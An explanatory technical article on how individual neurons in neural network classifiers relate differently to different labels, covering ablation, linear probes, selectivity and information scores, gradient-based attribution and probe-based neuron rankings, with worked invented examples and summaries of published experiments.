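# Class-wise asymmetry in neuron sensitivity: specialised and shared neurons in neural network classifiers

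## Classifiers, neurons and per-label measurement

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, called labels or classes. Between input and output it computes many intermediate values, called neurons. Class-wise asymmetry in neuron sensitivity is unevenness in how the labels depend on these neurons. Some neurons matter to one label and others to many, and some labels depend on a handful of neurons while others depend on hundreds. The phrase "class-wise asymmetries" appears in *SYNAPSE* (2026), by Sánchez Ochoa, Martínez Beltrán and Huertas Celdrán, a framework for testing text and malware classifiers, but researchers were ranking neurons label by label well before that.

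Because some neurons matter more to some labels than to others, deleting neurons to shrink a network can severely reduce accuracy on one label while barely changing the average. Removing a network's ability to recognise only one label involves finding the neurons that only that label depends on.

### One photograph through a small classifier

A hypothetical classifier sorts photographs into cat, dog and truck. Each photograph enters as a grid of pixel values. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, mostly by taking weighted sums and applying a simple nonlinear function to the results. The last hidden layer of this classifier produces four numbers, though real layers produce hundreds or thousands. Each number is an activation, and each position in the list is a neuron. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) defines a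 neuron in the same way, as the output of a single dimension of any network component. By this definition, one layer of the base version of BERT, a much-studied language model, has 768 neurons. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, the usual unit is a whole channel, which consists of one filter's outputs at every position.

The final layer converts activations into logits, one raw score per label. To get the logit for truck, the network multiplies each activation by that neuron's weight for truck and adds up the products. Most classifiers also add a constant for each label, which this example omits. The numbers below are for one photograph of a truck.

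| Neuron | Activation | Weight for cat | Weight for dog | Weight for truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | +3 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | +2 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The logits are 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 for truck, 1 for cat and 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 for dog. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit, which gives 2.72 for cat, 1.65 for dog and 7.39 for truck, and divides each result by their sum. The probabilities are 23% for cat, 14% for dog and 63% for truck, so the predicted label is truck.

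The label with the largest logit always gets the largest probability, so one can find the prediction without computing softmax. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

### Silencing and probing

Ablating, or silencing, a neuron means replacing its activation with a fixed value, usually zero, and running the rest of the network as usual. Silencing neuron 1 on this photograph lowers the truck logit from 2 to −1 and leaves the other two logits unchanged. The network now predicts cat, with a probability of 57%, and the probability of truck drops to 8%. Silencing any one of the other three neurons leaves the prediction as truck. Neuron 4 has by far the largest activation of the four, but removing it changes nothing because all its weights are zero.

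The network's own weights connect neurons in the last hidden layer directly to the labels. Neurons in earlier layers affect the labels only through the layers that follow, so researchers often fit a separate connection, called a linear probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) sets out the standard method. Researchers freeze the network, record the activations *h* of a layer on many labelled inputs, and train a separate classifier of the form softmax(*Wh* + *b*) to predict the labels from them. Training adjusts only *W*, a table of weights, and *b*, a list of constants. Like the table above, *W* has one weight for every pairing of neuron and label, and researchers can obtain it for any layer.

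### Scoring each label separately

A single photograph is weak evidence, so researchers usually silence a neuron and rerun the network on a whole test set. Suppose the test set has 60 cats, 30 dogs and 10 trucks. The intact network labels 57 cats, 27 dogs and nine trucks correctly. It mislabels three cats as dogs, three dogs as cats and one truck as a cat. With neuron 1 silenced, it mislabels seven more trucks as cats, and its other predictions stay the same.

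| Measure | Intact network | Neuron 1 silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 93% | 86% |
| Truck recall | 90% | 20% |
| Truck precision | 100% | 100% |
| Truck F1 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Cat recall | 95% | 95% |
| Cat precision | 93% | 84% |
| Cat F1 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Macro F1 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

Recall for a label, which is the same as accuracy on that label, is the share of the label's examples that the network classifies correctly. The class accuracy drop is the fall in recall after an ablation. Here it is 70 percentage points for truck and zero for cat and dog, while overall accuracy falls by seven points. Precision for a label is the share of inputs given that label that actually belong to it. The damaged network labels only two photographs as trucks, and both are trucks, so its precision on truck is 100% even though it misses eight trucks in ten.

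F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low whenever either of them is low. In the table, cat F1 falls from 0.94 to 0.89 although the network classifies every cat photograph exactly as before, because trucks misclassified as cats lower cat's precision. In an ablation experiment, a fall in a label's F1 is therefore weaker evidence than a fall in its recall that the label depended on the silenced neuron.

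Giving the whole network a single score requires averaging over labels. Macro F1 is the plain mean of the per-label F1 scores, so ten trucks count as much as sixty cats. Weighted F1 weights each label's score by its share of the test examples. In scikit-learn, a standard software library, the number of examples with a label is called its "support". In the invented experiment, weighted F1 falls by 0.09 and macro F1 by 0.22. Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues use the macro average in their silencing experiments so that common labels cannot mask damage to rare ones.

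The macro F1 of an unchanged classifier can shift when the mix of test examples shifts, because precision for one label depends on how many examples of the other labels the test set contains (Opitz, 2024, *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*). Macro recall, the plain mean of the per-label accuracies, does not have this problem. Papers also differ in how they compute macro F1. Some average precision and recall over labels first and then take the harmonic mean. On the damaged network, this method gives 0.78 instead of 0.71, and *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) shows that the gap can reach 0.5. Macro F1 scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same formula.

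### The sensitivity matrix

A sensitivity matrix has a row for each neuron and a column for each label, and each entry measures how strongly that neuron affects that label. One way to fill it is to silence each neuron in turn and record how much the accuracy for each label drops. There are several other ways, and the quickest for the invented classifier is to use the absolute values of the final layer's weights.

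| Neuron | Cat | Dog | Truck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row shows which labels one neuron contributes to. Neuron 1 is tied only to truck, neuron 2 to dog and truck, neuron 3 to all three labels, and neuron 4 to none. If ablation confirms this pattern, neuron 1 is a specialised neuron and neuron 3 is a shared neuron. Removing a specialised neuron harms one or a few labels much more than the rest, while a shared neuron contributes to many labels.

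Each column shows which neurons one label depends on. Truck depends on three neurons and dog on two. Cat depends only on neuron 3, so silencing that neuron makes the cat logit zero for any photograph.

The term "class-wise asymmetry" covers two kinds of unevenness. Along a row, one neuron's ties to the various labels differ in strength. Between columns, some labels depend on fewer neurons than others. The two do not always occur together. Cat depends on only one neuron, the fewest of the three labels, but that neuron is the most widely shared in the layer, so a label that depends on few neurons may have none of its own.

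According to Sajjad and colleagues, research on neurons examines both which neurons go with a given concept and which concepts go with a given neuron. Much practical work instead ranks neurons by overall importance, usually by adding up each neuron's scores across all labels. Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues base their global ranking on the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's probe weights over all labels. Their ranking for a particular label uses only the weight for that label.

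On the invented matrix, the global ranking is neuron 3, neuron 2, neuron 1, neuron 4. The ranking for truck puts neuron 1 first, with three times the weight of any other. Pruning the lower half of the global ranking removes neurons 1 and 4. Losing neuron 4 does no harm, but neuron 1 is the only neuron with a positive weight for truck, so the classifier now labels the photograph from the start of the section as a cat. Because the global ranking sums across labels, a neuron with modest ties to every label can outrank one that is essential to a single label. The more labels a classifier has, the more easily this can happen. Ranking neurons separately for each label avoids the problem but produces as many lists as there are labels.

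### Responding, carrying information and being necessary

How the matrix is filled matters, because at least three properties could be meant by a neuron's "tie" to a label. The neuron may respond to the label, meaning that its activation is high on that label's examples. It may carry information about the label, meaning that its activation alone helps predict the label. Or the network may depend on it, meaning that accuracy on the label falls without it.

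Neuron 4 shows how much a neuron's response to a class can differ from its effect on the network's output. Suppose its activation is close to 3 on every truck and close to zero on every cat and dog. A probe using only that neuron could pick out the trucks almost perfectly, yet the network's output does not depend on it. Neuron 4 would have the highest value in the truck column of a matrix of average activations, but its row in a matrix of ablation effects would be all zeros.

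A neuron can also affect predictions without carrying any information about the label. For example, a fifth neuron might have a weight of +1 for truck and an activation of 3 on every photograph, which is uninformative because it never varies. But the network's predictions depend on the constant 3 this neuron adds to the truck logit, and silencing it could make the network misclassify many trucks as cats.

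Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, describe the distinction as "what information is present versus what is used". A probe tests what information is present. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes the main limitation of probes to the fact that researchers train them separately from the model, so a probe's success does not show whether the model uses the same information. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain this in terms of causal inference. A probe establishes an association and an ablation establishes the effect of an intervention, and evidence of an association does not justify claims about the effect of an intervention.

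A large weight doesn't prove that the network needs a neuron either, even when the weight is the network's own. A neuron with a weight of +2 for every label would have a total of 6 and top the global ranking above, but silencing it would not change any prediction because it raises all three logits by the same amount. Ablation comes closest to measuring need, but an effect of zero is also ambiguous. If two neurons carry the same signal, the network may work without either one but not without both, so silencing them one at a time would make each look dispensable.

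## What it means for a neuron to be sensitive to a label

The entries of a sensitivity matrix can be any of several scores, and two scores can rate the same neuron in opposite ways. The scores in this section use only the network's own activations, weights and gradients, not a linear probe.

### Response to a label

The simplest response score is a neuron's mean activation on one label's examples minus its mean activation on all other examples. The size of this difference depends on an arbitrary scale. Many networks use the ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. In such a network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doubles the difference but leaves every prediction the same.

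The class selectivity index removes the scale. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μmax − μ−max) / (μmax + μ−max)

Here μmax is the neuron's mean activation on its preferred label, the one with the highest mean, and μ−max is its mean activation across the other labels. If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0, when all labels have the same mean, to 1, when the neuron is active for only one label.

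Consider a ReLU neuron with mean activations of 10 on cats, 9 on dogs and 0 on trucks. The mean over dogs and trucks is 4.5, so the index is 5.5 / 14.5 = 0.38. A neuron with means of 1, 0 and 0 has an index of 1. The first neuron never activates on trucks, so any activation rules out truck, but it scores low because the index compares the preferred label only with the average of the rest. The second neuron may have little effect on predictions despite its higher score. Its index would still be 1 if its mean on cats were 0.001. The index also ignores outgoing weights. If the neuron's weight for cat is zero, it adds nothing to the cat logit, and if the weight is 0.1, it adds an average of 0.1 on cats, which will rarely change a prediction.

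Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) constructed more extreme cases in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. A neuron that is active on only one image has an index of 1. A neuron that is highly active on every image, but slightly more active on one label's images than on any others, has an index of 0.06, even though the images that activate it most all have that label.

They also measured neurons in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 1,000 labels. In the last hidden layer, the average index was 0.85 for a neuron's preferred label and 0.83 for its second. One neuron scored 0.81 for both maypole and chainsaw, but the most common label among the 100 images that activated it most was orangutan, with 14 images. Such near-ties are possible because a neuron outputs zero for many images, so its average over the other labels stays low whichever label one picks. Leavitt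 and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, likewise suggest that inactivity alone can give a neuron a high index, even if the images that activate it most don't share a label.

Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Unlike the index, it gives credit to a neuron that carries some information about many labels. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, reduce the activation to a state *T*, either on or off, and compute

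I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y)

where H(T) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the neuron's state and H(T | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the label *Y* is known. A neuron that is on for exactly one of 1,000 equally common labels has a mutual information of only 0.011 bits. A neuron that is on for exactly half of the labels has 1 bit.

To avoid overlooking the first kind of neuron, Amjad and colleagues propose a second score. For each label, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the distribution of the neuron's states on that label is from its distribution overall. The neuron's score is the largest of these values. It is about 10 bits for the one-label neuron and 1 bit for the other, which reverses their order. The values for all labels would together form one row of a sensitivity matrix.

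Amjad and colleagues also describe cases where these scores are misleading. If one label is very easy to recognise, every neuron in a layer may have its largest divergence on that label, so the ranking reflects only that label. Two neurons with identical outputs can both score highly, although the network needs only one of them. In a task with two labels, the correct label may depend on whether exactly one of two neurons is on. Each neuron alone can then have zero mutual information with the label, even though the pair determines it. The scores also tend to rise in deeper layers, so Amjad and colleagues advise against comparing neurons from different layers.

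### How often a neuron is active

Another response score uses only how often a neuron's activation is above zero. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, devised it to find neurons tied to particular languages in large language models, and Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, apply it to categories of sound. Let p(y) be the share of label *y*'s examples on which the neuron is active. Dividing each p(y) by the sum over all labels gives proportions q(y) that add up to 1. The activation-probability entropy is

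−Σ q(y) ln q(y)

and a low value means that the neuron's activity is concentrated on a few labels. A neuron active on 90% of cats, 10% of dogs and no trucks has an entropy of 0.33. One that is equally often active on all three has the maximum, ln 3 = 1.10.

A neuron active on 0.9% of cats, 0.1% of dogs and no trucks also has an entropy of 0.33, because the division removes the overall rate. Tang and colleagues therefore keep a low-entropy neuron only if its activation probability for at least one language exceeds the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same cutoff to decide which languages a neuron belongs to, since the entropy doesn't identify them. Kawamura and colleagues first discard the least active 5% of neurons, then keep the 1% or 2% with the lowest entropy, and select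 among these by activation probability for each label.

The entropy also ignores how strong the activation is. A neuron with an activation of 0.1 on every cat and dog and 10 on every truck has the maximum entropy. Using mean activations instead would fix this case, but it did worse in a test by Tang and colleagues on the language model LLaMA-2. Silencing the neurons selected for Indonesian by mean activation also harmed the model's Spanish, whereas silencing those selected by frequency mostly harmed the intended language.

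### Contribution to a logit

None of these response scores measures how the network uses an activation. A neuron's contribution to a label is the amount it adds to that label's logit, which is its activation multiplied by its weight for the label.

In *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, Xin, Lin and Yu (2019) built a full sensitivity matrix from contributions. They trained an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and carries information forward, to find names in CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of labelled text. The network had one layer of 50 neurons and used nine labels. B-PER marks the first word of a person's name and I-PER marks any later word in it. Places (LOC), organisations (ORG) and miscellaneous names (MISC) have B and I labels of their own, and O marks words outside any name. The network's F1 score was 86.4, compared with 89.5 for a more elaborate model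 built with the same software.

Their sensitivity score for neuron *i* and label *j* is

s(i, j) = mean of W(i, j) × h(i) over words predicted as *j* − mean of W(i, j) × h(i) over all other words

where h(i) is the neuron's activation and W(i, j) its weight for the label. Because the weight is the same for every word, s(i, j) equals the weight multiplied by a difference of mean activations. A neuron therefore needs both a response and a connection to score highly. The averages use the labels that the network predicts, right or wrong, so a label it never predicts has no score.

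Two kinds of neuron can still receive misleading scores. If a neuron's activation never varies, its difference of means is zero, even if the network relies on the constant amount the neuron adds to a logit. A neuron can also score positively for a label when it is inactive on every input with that label. Suppose a neuron in the photograph classifier is active only on cats and has a weight of −2 for truck. Its contribution to the truck logit is zero on trucks and negative on cats, so its truck score is positive. Silencing it would leave the logits for every truck photograph unchanged, but the network might start to mislabel cats as trucks.

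### Fifty neurons and nine labels

Five neurons from the matrix that Xin and colleagues published show how much neurons in a single layer can differ. The table has a column for each neuron and a row for each label.

| Label | Neuron 7 | Neuron 10 | Neuron 17 | Neuron 28 | Neuron 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| I-PER | −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
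| B-LOC | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.17 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| I-LOC | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 1.71 | 0.26 |
| B-ORG | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| I-ORG | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 1.48 | 0.73 |
| B-MISC | −0.08 | 1.05 | −0.01 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| I-MISC | 0.00 | −0.01 | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.00 |
| O | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.60 |

Xin and colleagues use neurons 10, 17 and 7 as examples of three types. Neuron 10 is sensitive to one label, neuron 17 to two, and neuron 7 to none. Neuron 17's two labels, the first word of a place name and a later word of a miscellaneous name, have no obvious connection. Neuron 28's top labels are more clearly related. It ranks first for I-LOC, I-ORG and I-MISC, which all mark later words in names other than people's. The number of neurons that score above 0.5 also differs by label, with fourteen for O but only six each for I-ORG and I-MISC.

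To test the scores, Xin and colleagues ranked the neurons for one label and silenced them one by one in that order, keeping the earlier ones silenced. They computed the ranking on one set of text and measured accuracy on another. For each label they tested (B-PER, B-MISC, B-LOC and I-ORG), accuracy on that label fell much faster than accuracy on the others, and overall accuracy changed little. The comparison between labels is the stronger evidence, because most words in ordinary text are not part of a name, so overall accuracy can stay high even when accuracy on a name label falls sharply. The experiment had no control in which neurons were silenced in random order.

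Neuron 38 ranks seventh for B-LOC and fourth for I-ORG. When Xin and colleagues silenced neurons in the B-LOC order and reached neuron 38, accuracy on I-ORG fell as well. Silencing it in the I-ORG order also lowered accuracy on B-LOC, but by less. The rankings for B-PER and B-MISC share fewer top neurons, and silencing neurons in either order did less damage to the other label.

Xin and colleagues then trained three more networks with different random starting points and, within each network, measured how the scores for each pair of labels correlated across neurons. The neuron numbers have no common meaning across networks, but the relations between labels recurred:

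- The B and I labels for the same kind of name generally had positive correlations.
- I-LOC, I-ORG and I-MISC had positive correlations with one another.
- A B label and an I label for different kinds of name generally had a negative correlation.
- O had negative correlations with all four I labels.

The authors suggest that the neurons carry at least two sorts of information, the kind of name and whether a name has already begun. The second would explain the negative correlations with O, the label for words outside any name, because the word after an O can begin a name but can't continue one.

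### Gradients

Contribution requires a direct weight from the neuron to the logit, so it is defined only for the last hidden layer. In earlier layers, the corresponding quantity is the gradient, which is the rate at which a label's logit changes when a small change in the neuron's activation passes through the later layers. In the last hidden layer, the gradient equals the weight. Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates how much the logit would fall if the activation were zero. The estimate is exact when the logit depends linearly on the activation.

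*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) describes how gradient times activation can misstate a neuron's effect on a logit when that effect is not linear. Suppose a neuron with activation *y* adds the smaller of *y* and 1 to the logit. At *y* = 2 the effect has levelled off, so the gradient and gradient times activation are both zero, although silencing the neuron would lower the logit by 1. Now suppose the neuron instead adds *y* − 1 when *y* is above 1, and nothing otherwise. At *y* = 1.1 it adds only 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so gradient times activation is 1.1, eleven times the amount the neuron adds.

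Integrated gradients avoid both errors by using the gradient at many points instead of one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defined the method for inputs such as pixels. The method starts from an uninformative baseline, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input. Each pixel's score is its total change multiplied by its average gradient along that line. The scores add up to the difference between the network's output on the real input and on the baseline, a property called completeness.

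Dhamdhere and colleagues extended this to hidden neurons and named the result conductance. As the input moves from the baseline to its real value, conductance multiplies each small change in the neuron's activation by the gradient at that point and sums the products. With a baseline activation of zero, the two neurons above get the correct values of 1 and 0.1. Completeness also holds across the neurons of a layer. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that a neuron's total conductance equals integrated gradients computed directly on the hidden layer, which makes it easier to calculate.

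Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several channel scores with how far the predicted label's logit fell when they silenced one channel at a time, using 100 ImageNet photographs. The correlation was 0.07 for activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation. They caution that silencing single channels is much like taking a gradient, which favours gradient times activation. In another test, they averaged each score over a label's images, used the averages to select a few channels, and trained small classifiers on those channels alone. With five channels, average accuracy was 69% for conductance, 57% for gradient times activation and 47% for activation.

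### Scores that barely change with the label

A score computed for one label may still mostly identify features that support several labels. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tested for this problem in saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a method rates as important for a label. Grad-CAM, one of the best-known methods, multiplies each channel's activations by the average gradient of the label's logit with respect to that channel, and sums the results.

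For each correctly classified image, Williamson and colleagues made one map for the most probable label and another for the runner-up, then compared the top 5% of pixels in each. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. They tried five existing methods for making these maps on four ImageNet networks, and half of the 20 combinations failed. Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet, and that result depended on the layer. When they used DenseNet's final normalisation layer instead of its final convolutional layer, four of the five methods failed.

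Some overlap between the maps is reasonable. For example, if the two most probable labels are both birds, the evidence for each is in the same part of the photograph. Different channels can also be active in the same place, so overlapping maps don't prove that the underlying channel scores are the same.

Williamson and colleagues' own method, CASE, averages the gradients for the labels that the network most often confuses with the target. It then removes the component of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as that average. CASE passed on all four networks. Masking the pixels it selected generally reduced the network's confidence about as much as masking those selected by other methods, though two methods had a larger effect on the VGG network. A simpler correction for a sensitivity matrix is to subtract from each score the neuron's average score over the other labels,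 so that a neuron that raises every logit equally scores zero.

### Contributions on each input

Averaging over a label's examples hides how contributions vary between inputs. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) computes a separate matrix of weights times activations for each input. Each entry is one neuron's contribution to one unit in the next layer. In the final layer those units are the labels, so the entries are the same products that Xin and colleagues averaged.

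Khaitan and Banerjee count an entry as significant if its absolute size passes a threshold based on the sum of its row. They record how often each entry is significant for each label, then compare these frequencies between labels using KL divergence. In the image classifier InceptionV3, the mean divergence between labels was 0.365 after normal training on ImageNet, compared with 0.008 before training and 0.012 after training on randomly shuffled labels, which the network can only memorise. By contrast, distances between the activations alone were almost twice as large with shuffled labels as with real ones. Labels in a normally trained network therefore differ in which connections make large contributions. The experiment did not test whether the network needs those connections.

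When Khaitan and Banerjee compared each label's average matrix instead, the differences almost vanished, possibly because of how they turned the averages into probabilities. The resulting rows had an entropy of 7.625, almost exactly that of a uniform distribution over the 2,048 neurons that feed InceptionV3's final layer, so the conversion probably flattened any differences. The averages in Xin and colleagues' much smaller network varied widely between labels.

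### Need, and cases where the measures disagree

Need is how much worse the network performs on a label when a neuron is silenced. It can be measured as the drop in accuracy on that label's examples or as the rise in their average loss, the error that training minimises. The result depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing activations at their mean did more damage than fixing them at zero, while Amjad and colleagues found a few cases of the opposite.

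The following neurons get conflicting scores for the label truck.

| Neuron | High score for truck | Low or zero score for truck | Truck accuracy lost when it alone is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active only on trucks, with outgoing weights of zero | Selectivity index, mutual information | Contribution, gradient | None |
| Active only on trucks, with a weight of +2 for every label | Selectivity index, contribution, gradient | Contribution minus the average for other labels | None |
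| Same activation on every photograph, with a positive weight for truck only | Contribution, gradient | Selectivity index, mutual information, Xin and colleagues' score | Possibly large |
| Active only on cats, with a negative weight for truck | Xin and colleagues' score | Contribution on truck photographs | None, but cats may become trucks |
| Active on one truck photograph out of thousands | Selectivity index, entropy score without a threshold | Mutual information, average contribution | One photograph at most |
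| Strongly active on trucks, but past the point where its effect levels off | Selectivity index, conductance | Gradient, gradient times activation | Possibly large |
| One of two identical neurons active only on trucks, with positive weights for truck | All of the above | None | Possibly none |
| One of two neurons that identify trucks only in combination | None of the response scores | Selectivity index, mutual information | Possibly large |

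## Ranking neurons for each label with a linear probe

A linear probe gives each neuron in any layer a weight for each label. The labels can be ones the network never outputs, such as the part of speech of each word that a translation system reads. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) used probe weights to produce a ranking of neurons for each label and a merged ranking for all labels, a method they named Linguistic Correlation Analysis.

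### Fitting the probe

The first two steps are the usual ones for a linear probe: record the activations *z* on every word of a labelled text, then train a softmax classifier, also called multinomial logistic regression, to predict the labels from them. Training looks for the weights θ, one for each pairing of neuron and label, that minimise the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log P(correct label | z) + λ₁ Σ |θ| + λ₂ Σ θ²

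The first sum runs over the words in the training text and grows when the probe gives the correct labels low probabilities. The other two sums run over all the weights. The L1 penalty, λ₁ Σ |θ|, pushes weights to zero if they contribute little. The L2 penalty, λ₂ Σ θ², mainly penalises large weights. Using both penalties is called the elastic net.

Using both penalties helps when two neurons have identical activations. Suppose the probe needs a combined weight of 2 from the pair. The L1 penalty is the same for weights of 2 and 0 as for weights of 1 and 1, so a ranking could put one neuron at the top and the other at the bottom. The L2 penalty is 4λ₂ for 2 and 0 but 2λ₂ for 1 and 1, so the probe splits the weight evenly and the two neurons rank together. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites this arbitrary choice among correlated neurons as a known weakness of probes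 that use L1 alone.

The penalties also reduce the probe's accuracy. On English parts of speech, an L1 strength of 0.001 lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 82.8%, while an L2 strength of 0.001 lowered it only to 93.7%. Dalvi and colleagues set both strengths to 0.00001, which gave 93.4%.

### From weights to rankings

The third step ranks the neurons by their weights. Here are invented weights for a probe with five neurons and three labels.

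| Neuron | Noun | Verb | Article | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +3.2 | 3.7 |
| 2 | +3.0 | −2.4 | −0.4 | 5.8 |
| 3 | −2.6 | +3.2 | −0.3 | 6.1 |
| 4 | +2.3 | −1.6 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 5 | +1.8 | −2.6 | +0.1 | 4.5 |
| Weight mass | 10.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 24.0 |

Sorting a label's column of weights by absolute value, from largest to smallest, ranks the neurons for that label. For nouns, the order is neurons 2, 3, 4, 5, 1. The label's weight mass is the sum of its absolute weights, and its salient neurons are the highest-ranked ones that together make up a chosen share of that mass.

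| Share of weight mass | Noun | Verb | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 50% | 2, 3 | 3, 5 | 1 |
| 75% | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 5, 2 | 1 |

Neuron 5 ranks second for verbs despite its negative weight, because strong evidence against a label also helps the probe. A negative weight can also raise the logit, when the neuron's activation is negative. In one of the translation models that Dalvi and colleagues studied, one neuron had strongly positive activations on present-tense verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative activations on past-tense verbs such as "misappropriated".

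The method builds the merged ranking by starting from a very small share, such as 1%, and listing the salient neurons of every label. It then raises the share step by step and appends any neuron not yet on the list. In the example, neurons 1, 2 and 3 are on the list from the start, since each is the top neuron for one label. Neuron 5 enters when the share passes 32%, because reaching that share for verbs takes a second neuron. Neuron 4 enters when the share passes 56%, because reaching that share for nouns takes a third.

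Sánchez Ochoa and colleagues use a simpler global rule, which ranks neurons by the sum of their absolute weights. This gives the order 3, 2, 5, 4, 1. Neuron 1 comes last even though it holds 80% of the weight mass for articles.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, nevertheless preferred to average the absolute weights, which gives the same order as summing them. They objected that the merged ranking gives each label an equal number of places. If one label has ten important neurons and another has two, the first ten places would include three unimportant neurons for the second label. The published procedure instead selects neurons that cover the same share of each label's weight mass, so a label with concentrated weights contributes fewer neurons, as articles do in the example. But a label whose weights are all small and similar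 contributes many, whether or not any of them is important.

Evidence on which rule works better is mixed. Antverg and Belinkov found averaging better in early experiments. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, found the opposite when they kept only the top 20% of BERT's neurons in a trained part-of-speech probe. The merged ranking gave 90.2% accuracy, and a ranking by weight magnitude gave 67.9%. On labels for word meaning, the two rankings gave 84.3% and 61.6%, while a random 20% of neurons gave 64.3%.

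### Tests on translation and language models

Dalvi and colleagues applied the method to LSTM networks they had trained to translate between English, French and German, and to LSTM language models, which predict the next word. They trained each probe on 20,000 sentences and tested it on 4,000, using labels from automatic taggers.

The rankings were checked by masking, which set all but the selected neurons to zero and tested the existing probe, and by retraining, which fitted a new probe to the selected neurons alone. The accuracies below are for a translation model on English parts of speech.

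| Neurons kept | After masking | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The masking result is weaker evidence than it looks because the bottom neurons are, by construction, those with the smallest weights, so a probe that keeps only them has almost no weight left to base its predictions on. It scores 15.8%, close to the 14.3% that the probe scored under the strongest penalties, presumably by giving every word the same label. Retraining is a fairer comparison because the new probe can give the bottom neurons larger weights, and the top neurons still score 8.5 points higher.

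Averaged over all the tasks, retraining on the top 10% of neurons beat retraining on the bottom 10% by 12.8 points in the translation models and by 25.5 points in the language models. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that translation models spread information over more neurons, but note that the two kinds of model also differ in design, since the translation models read each sentence in both directions and the language models in only one.

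In a separate experiment, Dalvi and colleagues measured translation quality, which neither check involves. They silenced neurons inside a translation model in the order of the part-of-speech ranking. Quality fell faster than when they silenced the neurons that another method rated least important, but more slowly than when they silenced those it rated most important. The neurons that help a probe identify parts of speech therefore overlap only partly with those that matter most for translating. Because the experiment scored whole translations, it doesn't show whether silencing the top noun neurons harms nouns in particular.

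### Why the lowest-ranked neurons still do well

Retraining the probe on the bottom 10% of neurons gives 80.6% because the network stores much of the same information in many places. A neuron that carries a noisy copy of a better neuron's signal gets a small weight while the better neuron is available. Without the better neuron, the new probe gives the noisy copy a larger weight, and it can combine many such copies into a fairly reliable signal. A low rank therefore means that a neuron added little to the probe given all the others, though it may still carry plenty of information about the label.

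Some of the duplicated information may only identify the word. Giving each English word its most frequent part of speech, without looking at the sentence, scores 91.6%. The full probe beats this baseline by 1.9 points, but does worse than the baseline in two of the twelve combinations of model, language and task.

Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad found even more redundancy in larger networks. They retrained part-of-speech probes on 5% of the neurons in each of three models, BERT, RoBERTa (BERT with a different training recipe) and XLNet (which learns to predict words in varying orders).

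| Model | All neurons | Top 5% | Random 5% | Bottom 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.2% | 95.9% | 94.1% | 93.2% |
| RoBERTa | 96.7% | 96.5% | 94.4% | 93.2% |
| XLNet | 96.2% | 96.5% | 95.2% | 91.2% |

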